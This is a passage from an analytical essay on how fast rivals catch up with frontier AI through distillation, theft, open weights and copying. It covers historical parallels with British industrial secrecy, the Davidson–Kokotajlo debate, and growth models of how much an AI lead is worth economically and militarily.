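How long DeepSeek took to catch up depends on the test. Raschka's index gives the full 130 days. DeepSeek's own tests put R1 level with a version of o1 that was about five weeks old. But on the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), R1 never reached o1, and neither had any other open model 11 months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had moved on to o3. So DeepSeek copied the idea within months, but matching the quality of OpenAI's product took much longer, at least on some tasks.

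OpenAI said within days that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. Its base model may well have picked up some of OpenAI's answers, if only because the web is full of them, but it could not have copied the reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. Published research and the knowledge that such a model could be built explain most of R1, and no government could have stopped either from spreading without stopping OpenAI from announcing its own product.

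### Other ways a lead leaks

Distillation requires access to the leader's model. The copier sends it many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the U.S. cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation, The Korea Times reports. Anthropic also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on.

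It is harder to say how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Thezvi thought Kimi K3 had clearly learned from Claude, but that this was far from the full explanation, since Kimi K3 was also the largest open model anyone had built. Anthropic acknowledges that a copier still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it. A laboratory could prevent distillation by keeping its model in-house, but it would lose the revenue from customers.

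Theft has no such limit, because a thief can take a model before its release. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week a copy was circulating on the internet. Methods can leak too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking hundreds of confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury later convicted him. A stolen model would eliminate the lag on the day of the theft, but the thief would fall behind again unless it could also build the next one.

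Rivals don't need to steal an open-weight model, because they can download it. Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight releases until R1, after which Chinese companies took over. A country that does no AI research of its own can therefore be about three months behind the public frontier for free, at least on paper. Tom's Hardware notes that the setup in a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, runs Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips, so most people who download the model can't use it. A government could afford the chips but might not be able to buy them.

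Rivals can learn less from physical goods than from software. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a few chips or robots and taking them apart. But taking a chip apart reveals what to make and very little about how to run the factory that makes it. That knowledge is mostly in people's heads, so it is harder to copy than files.

Fewer AI researchers have left the United States than the famous cases suggest. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, trained in the United States, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. But Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for trying out ideas. Qian concludes that the loss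 of talent is too small to affect the frontier. That is probably right about research capacity, but even one researcher who leaves can take a secret method to a rival.

### Britain's machines

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop rivals from copying its technology. Recruiting skilled workers for foreign industry had been illegal there since 1719. Parliament banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen in 1774 and extended the ban to models and plans in 1781.

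In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed under a partner of the cotton pioneer Richard Arkwright, sailed for America posing as a farm worker. The Rhode Island merchants who hired him already owned spinning machines built on Arkwright's principles but couldn't get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill running, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills from 1810 to 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom, and had one working in Massachusetts by 1814.

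Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843. These restrictions had completely failed to keep the technology in Britain.

Britain still benefited from its lead. Its share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to the figure Davidson uses, even as its machines and mechanics were moving abroad. Rivals took two decades to copy cotton spinning, and they then needed ironworks, machine builders and a trained workforce before the copy mattered much. A leading country can therefore become much richer than everyone else even while its technology spreads. But Britain's lead did not enable it to stop the United States and Germany from overtaking it in heavy industry before the end of the nineteenth century.

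The case also fits AI imperfectly. Britain had to watch thousands of mechanics, any of whom could build the machines they had tended. A government guarding a frontier model would have to watch only a few companies. But Slater needed about a year to rebuild his machines, while a stolen model would run as soon as the thief loaded it onto suitable chips.

### Leaks at human speed

Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether rivals will keep up by copying once AI does the research. Davidson expects a great deal of copying. If American companies have AI that can design almost anything, they will still need factories, raw materials and workers to make money from it, most of which are outside the United States. So the companies will compete to sell their AI's services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots on their existing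 machines. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, where German engineers can study them.

Washington could forbid such sales, but it would give up enormous revenue, and Chinese companies would be happy to serve the customers. Davidson therefore thinks that withholding technology would take a large, coordinated effort by the state. He can imagine an American-led bloc withholding it from authoritarian countries, or a small group doing so after a coup. He calls this the most uncertain part of his essay.

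In the online discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo accepted that the companies would sell abroad but did not think this would help the buyers much, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI makes research 100 times faster, he argued, foreign engineers will still need about as long as before to work out how a new product was made, and by then it will be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop once AIs replaced the people who know the secrets, and he expected the leader's AIs to defend its computers better than a rival's AIs could attack them.

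Davidson answered that if AI designs new technology 100 times faster, it should also copy it about 100 times faster, since copiers have clues that the inventor lacked. He thought spies and hackers had never done much to help rivals catch up. OpenAI gave away more by selling and describing o1 than it was likely to lose to espionage.

It then turned out that Kokotajlo had been imagining superintelligence on one side and unaided humans on the other, while Davidson had been imagining capable AI on both. Kokotajlo agreed that if both sides had similarly good AI, copying might speed up almost as much as research did.

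The size of the disagreement can be worked out from the o1 case. Suppose a rival working at today's speed needs four months to copy an advance, while the leader's research runs at 100 times today's speed.

| Speed of the rival's copying | Time to copy | What the leader adds meanwhile, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | about a day | 4 months of progress |
| 10 times today's | 12 days | 3 years |
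| Today's | 4 months | 33 years |

In the bottom row, the leader gains 33 years. Kokotajlo suggested in the same discussion that a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, could let a country as small as Israel beat the United States. In the top row, only the date has changed since 2024. So the dispute depends on how good the follower's AI is when the leader's research takes off, which in turn depends on how steep the takeoff is.

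Kokotajlo took his numbers from *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues in 2025. In it, when the leader reaches 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers. That would put the follower near the bottom of the table. Davidson estimated that six months in such a scenario might equal a millionfold gap in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. He conceded that with such a gap, Germany might well be too slow to catch up by using Chinese AI to reverse-engineer American products.

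But he still objected that the burst of software progress must run out eventually, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories took many more years after that, the followers would have time to recover. He also argued that if several American companies sold their AI, some would sell it to German firms that would use it to copy other American companies' products. Kokotajlo replied that a leader would keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best. He also expected the industrial build-out to start before the software race was over, and the leader to use its months of superiority to sabotage everyone else.

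Past cases of copying give Davidson some support, because o1 leaked through an announcement, which neither secrecy nor fraud laws would have prevented. They are weak evidence about Kokotajlo's scenario, because people did the research on both sides in all of them. Kokotajlo's argument about staff also has a weakness. If a laboratory is automated, a rival that steals the weights of the leader's best model gets all of its researchers at once, and is then held back mainly by its supply of chips. The argument therefore depends on his assumption that the leader can protect the weights.

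### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks governments can already do much to slow the copying. It considers a lead of 12 to 24 months attainable, but only if they close two channels. One is access to American chips, which Chinese companies smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting is simpler because U.S. export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The other channel is distillation, which Anthropic wants Congress to declare illegal.

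The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed both channels. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Other countries build on American AI, which gives Washington leverage to bargain with Beijing over safety. In the second, the channels stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then puts them to work faster than the United States does, in its economy and armed forces, and wins customers in poorer countries with models that are cheap and good enough.

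Anthropic gives no calculation for its figure of 12 to 24 months. The measured gap is about two to ten months with both chip evasion and distillation available, so the claim implies that together they save Chinese laboratories about a year. That is possible, but others who expect the same restrictions to work give smaller estimates. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold. Neither measure would have stopped DeepSeek from reading OpenAI's announcement.

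Anthropic also has money at stake. AISI found that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anything that holds back such competitors protects Anthropic's prices, and the paper's third request is for government support in exporting American AI. That request is in tension with the other two, because every new customer abroad can record a model's answers and is another account for American companies to police.

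Liang Wenfeng, the engineer who founded DeepSeek, took the opposite view of secrecy in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, before o1 existed. He said that when a technology is changing this fast, keeping it closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not prevent others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, so DeepSeek lost little by giving its models away. Liang had commercial reasons to say this, but R1 supported his claim within months. He also said in the interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, and Anthropic agrees with him on that point.

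## If AI is useful labour but does not transform the economy

In the modest case, AI adds about as much to the leading country's output as earlier technologies did. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the electricity boom of the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s. One extra point a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the modest case.

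The modest case is possible however capable the models become. AI might prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century and still raise national output slowly. Suppose a block of flats takes five years to complete: one for design, two for permits and two for construction. AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the total to four years. A better AI designer would save almost no more time, because the remaining four years depend on planning officers and building crews.

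### Why the effects could take decades

The best-known case that AI's effects will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a better language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a tool that writes software. People start using the product and learn by trial and error what it is good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws change to fit the technology. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model directly speeds up only the start of the process.

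In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used the electrification of factories as his example of the final stage. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with electric power and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that they could send power wherever they wanted it, and rebuilt their factories around the assembly line. This took 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks that this stage of AI has not really begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

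AI does reach its users much faster than electricity did. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people within a day. But the 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included dictation software. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

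The reasoning-model figure also counts against the argument, because use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. One barrier was therefore the model menu, which OpenAI could redesign by itself. Other barriers are harder to remove. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law, Narayanan and Kapoor expect both sides of a dispute to use AI to produce more work against each other, which would raise output per lawyer with little benefit to society.

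The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI may be able to do some of the adapting itself, for example by rewriting a company's old software, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. New firms built around AI would have nothing to reorganise and could take customers from the old ones. Licensing rules and physical work would still hold them back, but resistance inside established companies would matter less.

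Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI that improves itself, and they have become more open about it. In 2025 they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself. Narayanan said at the outset of his 2026 keynote that their framework holds unless and until there is a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still saw no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everybody out of work.

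### What AI has added so far

The American figures up to mid-2026 fit the modest case. Four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the evidence, mostly in June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appeared small. Productivity growth had picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is more open to the idea that AI explains part of the pickup.

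The IMF also estimates that AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). This growth need not reflect higher productivity, because a data centre counts as output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody later finds a good use for it. Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports forecasts that growth will slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, partly because banks expect AI spending to rise more slowly.

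Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a different kind of estimate, based on working hours. By this estimate, generative AI assists with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, which raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent if an assisted hour produces 25 percent more. The range is wide because it's hard to know how long people use AI on the days they use it.

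Economists often forecast AI's effect on productivity over the next decade by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that used this formula. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could do about 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4 percent, he estimated that productivity would rise by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel used more optimistic numbers, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

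Acemoglu based his figure for cost savings on experiments with early AI assistants. Agents that work for hours without supervision could save far more on each task, and firms could use them for more tasks, so his estimate now looks too low as a forecast. It may still describe the past two years fairly well.

The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69 percent of chief economists in a World Economic Forum survey expected AI to bring meaningful productivity gains within 12 months. World Bank research published in June 2026 suggests that AI's benefits could exceed those of electrification. Even so, overall growth could stay modest, because AI would be adding to a weak trend. The World Bank expects global productivity to grow by only about 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological change, down from 1.4 percent in the 2000s.

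### What three years are worth

Take two economies of equal size that grow at the same rate. AI then adds g to the leader's growth every year, and L years later it starts to add the same amount to the follower's. During those L years the leader pulls ahead by a factor of 1 + g each year. After that the two grow equally fast, and the gap stays where it is:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = (1 + g)^L

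| Extra growth from AI | 1 year behind | 3 years behind | 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% a year (Acemoglu) | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.68% a year (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.7% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% a year | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% a year | 10% | 33% | 2.6 times as large |
| 30% a year | 30% | 2.2 times as large | 14 times as large |

If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a three-year lead leaves the leader with an economy 3 percent larger. If it spends the same share of output on defence as its rival, its military budget can also be 3 percent larger. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts China's economy at around 65 percent of the size of America's. A three-year delay would reduce that to about 63 percent, which is too small a change to make America dominant. The two bottom rows show larger gaps, but they describe AI that replaces most workers.

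The formula assumes that AI adds to growth at a constant rate forever. Earlier technologies did so for a few decades at most. If AI's contribution ends after 20 years, the leader's growth slows first, the follower grows faster for another three years, and the gap closes from its maximum of 3 percent. But the formula would understate the gap if growth led to still faster growth.

It also assumes that the follower gains nothing from the leader's AI before adopting AI itself, but the leader's companies sell AI services and cheaper goods abroad. In a 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe, 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. Jumana Saleheen, chief economist at the asset manager Vanguard, called the countries that adopt AI without inventing it a second group of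 winners, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

The formula uses the same g for both countries. Suppose instead that AI adds 1 percentage point to the leader's annual growth but 1.5 points to the follower's, because the follower uses it more widely. The follower starts three years late and catches up nine years after the leader began. Ten years later it is 5 percent ahead. In the modest case, a small difference in how well countries use AI can outweigh a head start of several years.

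### Ding's theory of diffusion

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that great powers have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies more widely than their rivals did. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, keeps improving, has uses in many industries and works together with other innovations. Ding rejects the common view that a country rises by inventing the new technology of its age and dominating the industries around it.

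In Ding's account, a country spreads such a technology well if it trains many ordinary engineers. A few scientists can invent the technology, but thousands of firms need people who can adapt it to their work. During the first Industrial Revolution, British mechanics' institutes offered evening lectures, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanisation then spread across many British industries.

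By the late 19th century, Germany had the leading chemists and a famous chemical industry. The United States nevertheless overtook Britain as the leading economy, because American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing. They also applied basic chemical processes in many industries. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with America's rise.

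Japan is Ding's example of a challenger that failed. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread faster and further through the American economy, especially in services, and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s. He also tested statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those that trained more software engineers computerised more.

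David Kang, an international relations scholar, objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. With about half the population, it would have needed twice the output per person just to match it. His review is one of four in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, to which Ding replied. Kang also blames three decades without economic reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. If it had grown by 3 percent a year, it would have ended up almost as large as China's.

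Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. Those two figures can't use the same prices, since a country with half of America's population and 85 percent of its output per person would have an economy only a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent comes from converting output at market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. So Kang is probably right that Japan could not have become the larger economy, whatever it did with computers. Ding's explanation still works for the narrower question of why Japanese productivity stopped catching up.

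China has four times America's population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding does not think equal output would make China equally powerful, because a state has to spend much of a large population's output on welfare and domestic security. He measures power by both size and efficiency. But even if he is right about efficiency, China's size means it could use AI less well than the United States and still be a serious rival.

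Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, points out that in Ding's cases the gains came decades after the invention. Drezner means this as a criticism, since few politicians plan that far ahead. Such a long delay also implies that a head start of a year or two in AI would matter little compared with the next 30 years of training and investment.

### Who uses AI better

Ding expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI through its economy. He told The Wire China that America is better at spreading key technologies, and in his book he cites its larger base of software engineers, wider use of digital tools in business and greater capacity to absorb computing technology. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and that shutting out Chinese students who could add to the supply of AI engineers would hurt the United States.

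Since he wrote the book, however, China has adopted a policy much like the one he advised. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 calls for using AI in industry, science, public services and consumer products. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This target is a poor guide to productivity because it covers everything from phones to software agents, and officials have strong reasons to report success.

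China's official internet research centre, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Its surveys ask people whether they use it, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who works with AI all day. China has a clearer advantage in manufacturing. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements, but AI will be easier to add in factories that already have robots and technicians.

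Other observers, including Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), think the United States is better at building AI than at using it. Sullivan and Feldman write that many leading American laboratories bet on superintelligence and put more resources into huge training runs than into safe deployment or wide use. Washington talks about spreading American AI abroad but has yet to show that it can, while Beijing often sells technology to other countries together with loans and construction projects. The Federal Reserve economists' finding that most firms barely use AI also supports this view.

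Ding could accept nearly all of this. Even if the United States is worse at using AI than at building it, it may still use AI better than China does. No study measures use in both countries in the same way, so the comparison rests on indirect signs, which differ by industry. America probably leads in software and business services, and China in factories. Which country uses AI better may soon matter more than which has the better models. In the World Economic Forum survey, 69 percent of chief economists expected Chinese language models to catch up fully with American ones within a year. But chief economists are unlikely to be experts on this, and the forecast is also doubtful because Chinese models have never quite closed the gap.

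### Bounded and jagged AI

Sullivan and Feldman combine their three uncertainties, about superintelligence, copying and China's aims, into eight possible worlds and suggest a strategy for each.

They define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, whose progress reaches limits, at least for a while, and whose abilities are uneven. Such a system might be superb at mathematics and programming but struggle with judgement or physical work. It would still have impressive uses in science, business and war. If AI becomes superintelligent, they write, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If it is bounded and jagged, they see a weaker case for unlimited spending on frontier AI and a stronger one for putting existing systems to use.

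In the four worlds with bounded AI, the value of a lead depends on how easily others can copy it:

| | China races for the frontier | China concentrates on using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | A long innovation race; export controls slow China down | A comfortable American lead, with time for safety |
| Easy to copy | A race to spread AI; export controls help less and may backfire | AI resembles 5G, and the contest is over who supplies the world |

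Rivals have so far matched American models within months, so the present is much closer to the bottom row. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman would keep the United States at the frontier. They argue that if China raced, the United States would have to innovate at least as fast to stop Beijing from compromising America's cybersecurity and its military and intelligence advantages. They therefore think a short lead can matter for security even when it does little for the economy.

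Bounded and jagged AI is not quite the same as the modest case, because Sullivan and Feldman sort futures by what AI can do, whereas the modest case depends on how AI affects output. AI could stop well short of superintelligence and still replace most office workers, and growth would then be large. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for the reverse, in which AI is brilliant at research but the economy takes decades to absorb it. Evidence about which future is coming has to come from adoption, employment and productivity, because models could improve in either.

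### The exception of cyber operations

The obstacles that slow economic growth from AI mostly do not apply to attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy a product, train its staff, satisfy regulators and change how it works, while someone breaking into its computers needs only the model and a target. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore treat misuse separately from economic effects. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

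Slow adoption may even make the problem worse. AI can find flaws for defenders too, but someone must then install the repairs on old machines in power stations, ports and government offices, and some of these machines can't stop running for an update. A country with a six-month lead in finding flaws could break into a rival's networks before the rival had finished repairing them. The American lead looks especially large in this field, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models.

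Such a lead could be very valuable in a crisis or at the start of a war. It might expose an enemy's plans, disrupt its supplies or blind part of its air defence. For the lead to be decisive in Bostrom's sense, the leader would have to disable the rival's nuclear forces all at once and keep them disabled, but the most important systems are often cut off from outside networks and have backups that need no computer. Each attack also reveals a weakness that the victim can then repair. A state that breaks into thousands of systems in advance risks discovery every day, and investigators who find one intrusion may be able to trace the rest.

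The advantage would also be hard to keep. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match frontier AI within months, because the core techniques are widely known and copying them requires no material comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Restrictions on chips or model releases might give defenders some extra time, which Kapoor and Narayanan would use to strengthen defences throughout society.

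Even if AI does not transform the economy, it could give one side an important military advantage for half a year without making that side much richer. The leader would have to use this advantage before it ended. If the leader attacked and failed to disarm its rival, it would face a nuclear power whose relative economic size had barely changed and which now had good reason to retaliate.

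## If AI replaces most labour but research does not run away

In the middle case, AI and robots do most of today's work, in factories and on building sites as well as in offices. AI also helps with research, but AI itself improves gradually. The economy would still change a great deal, because firms could buy robots to do the work of people. Today a firm can buy a second factory, but the factory is of little use without people to run it, and a country has a limited number of workers. If robots could run the factory and build the next one, doubling both robots and machines would roughly double output, and the extra output would pay for more robots.

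No economy like this has existed, so estimates of its growth come from models. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes an Epoch AI model in which output would grow by about 30 percent a year if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000. The article also estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. People who expect such a takeoff think it would build up over five to 20 years.

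Part of the loop already exists inside AI companies, which sell their models' work, buy more compute with the revenue and use that compute to make better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies one economic model to both a country's output and a single company's revenue, and treats the loop's effect on companies as self-evident. The loop has had little visible effect on national output so far.

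Robots alone would make growth faster, but growth would not keep accelerating. Suppose the leader grows by 30 percent a year, while its rival gets the same robots three years later and grows by 2.5 percent a year until then. Over those three years, the leader's economy roughly doubles relative to its rival's. After that, both grow by 30 percent a year and the ratio stays the same. Since China's economy is about 65 percent as large as America's, a three-year American head start would leave the US economy about three times as large as China's. If China had the head start, its economy would end up about a third larger than America's.

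China could gain a head start in robots even if American AI models stay ahead, because Chinese factories already install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses how an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. It also raises the possibility that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The Cold War suggests that such a lead in output does not guarantee dominance. The Soviet Union matched the American nuclear arsenal, although the American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one for much of that time.

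### When growth depends on size

The gap will keep widening only if growth accelerates. Tom Davidson expects this to happen once AI and robots do research as well as production. More output then pays for more AI scientists, whose discoveries make every robot more productive, so doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of economies in which machines do essentially all the work, and growth also accelerates in some of them.

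In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson's formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

makes an economy's growth rate equal to k times its current output, so the larger of two economies grows faster and the ratio between them rises. Let the leader start at 100 and the follower at 70, and set k at 0.0003, so that the leader first grows by 3 percent a year and the follower by 2.1 percent. After 30 years the leader stands at 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, and the follower at 70 / (1 − 0.63), or about 189.

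| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth | Follower's output | Follower's growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 70 | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 143 | 4.3% | 89 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 121 | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 189 | 5.7% | 5.3 |

If both had grown by 3 percent a year, each would be nearly two and a half times its original size after 30 years, and the ratio would still be 1.4.

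The follower in this example is about 14 years behind on the same curve, far more than the year or two that strategists have in mind. A follower only one year behind would start out 3 percent smaller than the leader. The leader would be 30 percent larger than the follower after 30 years and four times as large after 33. Accelerating growth does little to widen a short lead until the very end, when output doubles in less than two years.

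The formula can't hold forever, because it gives the leader infinite output after 33 years and four months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI research rather than whole economies, describes two limits on this kind of growth. Growth has a maximum rate, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, and it eventually reaches a maximum level.

If the same limits apply to output, a cap on growth rates preserves a lead, but the leader eventually loses it when resources run short. Suppose no economy can grow faster than 30 percent a year, and the leader reaches that rate in year 30 and the follower in year 44. If growth compounds continuously, as in the formula, the leader is by then roughly 70 times as large as the follower. The ratio stays there until the leader runs short of energy or materials and stops growing, while the follower keeps growing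 and catches up. The leader could take a long time to reach that point. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that 5 percent of the solar energy available on Earth would power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body.

### Half the world's output

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade freely grow like one economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. A bloc of that size could keep trading with everyone else, but it would need the trade less than they would, so it could insist on terms that kept it growing faster.

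The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, but Davidson thinks it might pass half without its allies if it leads in AI. He compares it with Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He must be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from one to three up to eight to three, because a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold.

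The comparison is generous to Davidson's argument. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output peaked at about 9 percent around 1870, roughly three times its share in 1700. The increase is eightfold only when measured from about 1500. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's only tripled, the United States would produce half of world output, just short of what the argument requires.

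Davidson next considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs to grow. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that everyone would suffer. If the break cut every country's output to a third, an America that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. Fast growth would also speed up the recovery. An economy that loses two thirds of its output needs 37 years to recover at 3 percent growth, but only about four at 30 percent. He thinks a sudden break is less likely than a gradual separation or a trade deal in which the leader uses the threat of separation to get its way.

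But the losses would probably be unequal. If America produced 60 percent of world output, and the break cut American output by two thirds and everyone else's by half, the two sides would end up with equal output. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would avoid the worst of the chip problem, but it would still buy many of its refined minerals from China.

Another objection is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for its own members to be left behind. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that people take such risks when they stage coups, and that AI might help a bloc's members make binding promises. He puts more weight on two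 other replies. A bloc with a common ideology may have no similar basis for a further split, and a single country's government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

The ideology reply is weaker for an American-led bloc. The United States produces close to half of the bloc's output, so its partners would have good reason to fear being next. Japan and the Netherlands were already reluctant to join the chip controls.

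Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it has the only frontier AI, buys $1 trillion of machinery and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. To overtake that, the company's machinery would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion of machinery after nine months. He later thought the company's chances were better in the fast case, where a burst of software progress comes first.

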